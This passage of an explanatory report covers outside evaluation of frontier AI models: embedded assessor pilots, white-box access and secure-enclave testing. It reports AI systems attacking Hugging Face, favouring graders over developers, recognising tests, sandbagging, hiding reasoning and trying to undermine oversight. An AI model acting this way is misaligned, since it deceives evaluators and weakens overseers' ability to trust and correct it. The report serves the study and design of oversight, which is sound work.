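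The Code is more precise about time. Charnock and colleagues report that it sets a minimum of 20 business days for most model evaluations, more than four times as long as Apollo Research and the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

MINT Research reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028. The audits check compliance, so an auditor might complete one without looking inside a model.

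### Inspectors inside the companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details it could publish.

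Pressure for deeper access grew after autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A model might also misbehave partway through training and then learn to hide it.

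Apollo Research found some evidence that behaviour changes during training when it tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. MINT Research reports that, in a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version favoured the program that graded it over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. The tendency grew during training, so it would not have vanished before a final test, but the results show that one snapshot can give a poor idea of the rest of a training run.

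GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written by Charnock and seven others in September 2026, recommends placing independent evaluators inside developers, with employee-like access to staff, documents and internal systems. The evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. GovAI wants this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

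#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

An inspector could have "employee-like" access without access to the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that a developer may need to restrict raw weights even within its own organisation, in which case many employees might not have access to them either.

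In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based partly on internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

#### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with four organisations. The table lists the access that OpenAI and Transluce described. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the other three organisations.

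| Assessor | Subject | Access described | Activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers | Not specified |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Model internals included |
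| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not specified |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | Not specified |

An assessor can send questions to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from some point in training, without having its weights. OpenAI describes METR as "sampling" checkpoints, which Charnock and colleagues would count as black-box access. Apollo Research will also get the tools it needs for independent testing, which might include tools for studying activations but don't have to.

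Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse a model's internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI build safer models, but an assessment written mainly for the developer gives the public less evidence than one written for outside readers.

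Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will have six weeks of access starting in early December 2026. They can bring some of their own tools and tests and ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce accepts no payment but uses computing power that OpenAI pays for. It says the access isn't comparable to an employee's.

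OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn about serious flaws in those models from the report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

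#### What Apollo Research may be unable to conclude

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence that training rewarded models for trying to undermine oversight, that tests can elicit such attempts, and that models made such attempts during internal use. They will also assess whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

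Mowshowitz quotes passages describing the limits on what Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research also plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

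These limits would matter most if the team found no attempts to undermine oversight. A single transcript can prove that a model made such an attempt, but to conclude that no model did so during internal use, the team would need to know that it had seen enough of that use. An employee's informal remark may be the only hint that it hadn't.

#### Objections to the pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow in scope, that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research,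 Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, and OpenAI ran this one voluntarily, but six weeks or four months is well short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended.

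Developers can also influence publication by delaying it, as well as by redacting findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a model behaved deceptively, since publishing that usually gives attackers little to exploit.

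### Apollo Research's case for looking inside by default

Apollo Research, in collaboration with AVERI, published its case for white-box access in May 2026. The case begins with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Black-box testers can miss this when the model doesn't write it down.

From this, Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get:

- raw written reasoning, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards;
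- activations by default wherever someone could reasonably suspect test recognition or sandbagging, even if the model rarely mentions tests;
- an interface for suppressing test recognition, if the developer has built one for itself;
- the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

None of this requires anyone to hand over the weights, since a developer could return activations through an interface and apply the steering itself.

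The demand for equal access is the most persuasive of these. When Anthropic suppressed signs that Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more. An outsider without the access to do this would have seen the better behaviour and could not have measured the difference. If developers use a method to support their safety claims, outsiders need something like it to check those claims.

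Apollo Research has weaker support for its claim that evaluators must assume test recognition is always present and materially affects their results. Anthropic's tools found no sign of it in most of Mythos Preview's turns. The tools may have missed some cases, but this result doesn't support such a broad assumption. Apollo Research's argument that training can suppress a model's outputs more easily than its activations is plausible, but tools that read or changed activations barely helped on the AuditBench models with the most thorough secrecy training. Developers could also train models, deliberately or not, in ways that hide information from a particular tool.

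Deeper access would still let outsiders try methods they currently can't, but how much they would learn is harder to predict. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make outside evaluators' access produce useful results now that major companies have promised that access.

So far, access to a model has not guaranteed that inspectors judge it correctly. The testers in the sandbagging game could fine-tune the models and still misjudged most of them, and AuditBench's investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Nobody knows how often these tools would miss a problem, or raise a false alarm, on a frontier model that no one has tampered with.

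An access agreement can also exclude important questions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave three researchers unusually deep access. They spent six days on its premises and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the AI agents had communicated. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training.

### What deeper access costs

Developers have reason to limit access, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, even by estimates available in early 2025.

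Trade secrets can leak even if evaluators never get the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its design. Evaluators who find a way around a safety filter have information that an attacker would want. Those who work with several companies might accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could also help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack.

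Giving inspectors access also takes up staff time. Employees have to build the interfaces, answer questions, supervise visitors and read the reports, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting common standards, so that companies don't have to negotiate every agreement from the beginning.

They think developers can manage most of these risks with precautions that other industries already use:

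- temporary accounts that switch themselves off;
- permissions that cover only what each evaluator needs;
- logs of every file opened and every operation run;
- screening, escorts and document rooms for on-site visits;
- legal agreements on confidentiality.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends combining technical protections with on-site work and legal measures, and matching them to likely attackers' abilities.

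### Bringing the inspector's code to the model

White-box work creates a practical problem, because activations take up a lot of space. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per layer for each token. If each number takes 2 bytes, the main activations for one token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 megabytes

A 10,000-token transcript produces about 13 gigabytes of activations. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the activations from 11 such transcripts would take up more space than the whole model. A limit on outgoing data tight enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent an inspector from exporting raw activations.

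The usual way to protect the weights is to run the inspector's code on the developer's servers and release only the results. For example, an inspector could submit a probe to run on the model's activations and receive one score per transcript. If each run could release at most a kilobyte, stealing 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 140 million runs.

This arrangement protects the developer, but the inspector must trust the developer to run the submitted code on the right model. The developer can also see the inspector's test questions and could train future models to do well on them. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce the trust each side needs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May 2026 where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods. The methods included zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without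 revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that a reported score came from a particular set of weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

#### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read its contents. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this approach as a way to build trust in tests with secret questions.

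AVERI used unreleased questions from the standards group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that its software managed the submission, approval and running of the confidential material. MINT Research summarises the procedure for AVERI's test:

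1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that the enclave would run.
2. The hardware produced a signed record that let them check which code was running.
3. Encrypted weights and encrypted questions entered the enclave, where the model answered the questions.
4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. An earlier demonstration, in 2024, ran a five-row test on GPT-2, by then an old and very small model.

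Both sides also had code they wanted to keep secret. The software lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data over the network. In the pilot, some of Google's code was both closed to inspection and outside the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

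*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report, describes a pilot that hid the evaluators' questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluators. The evaluators sent questions and received answers but could not look inside the model, so this was black-box testing with better privacy. Its main benefit was to fix a real weakness of ordinary black-box tests, in which the developer can learn the questions.

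The same equipment could in principle support white-box work, since an approved program inside the enclave could read activations and release only a score. The computing overhead might be modest. MINT Research cites measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA that put it below 5%, and reports that legal agreements and code review were the greater expense. That expense would be higher for white-box inspection, which often proceeds by trial and error. An investigator who notices an odd feature will want to run a new script at once, but both sides would have to approve it first.

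Model size is another obstacle. The pilot's model fit on a single graphics processor, but the largest models run on many at once. The project next aims to extend the encryption to groups of connected machines.
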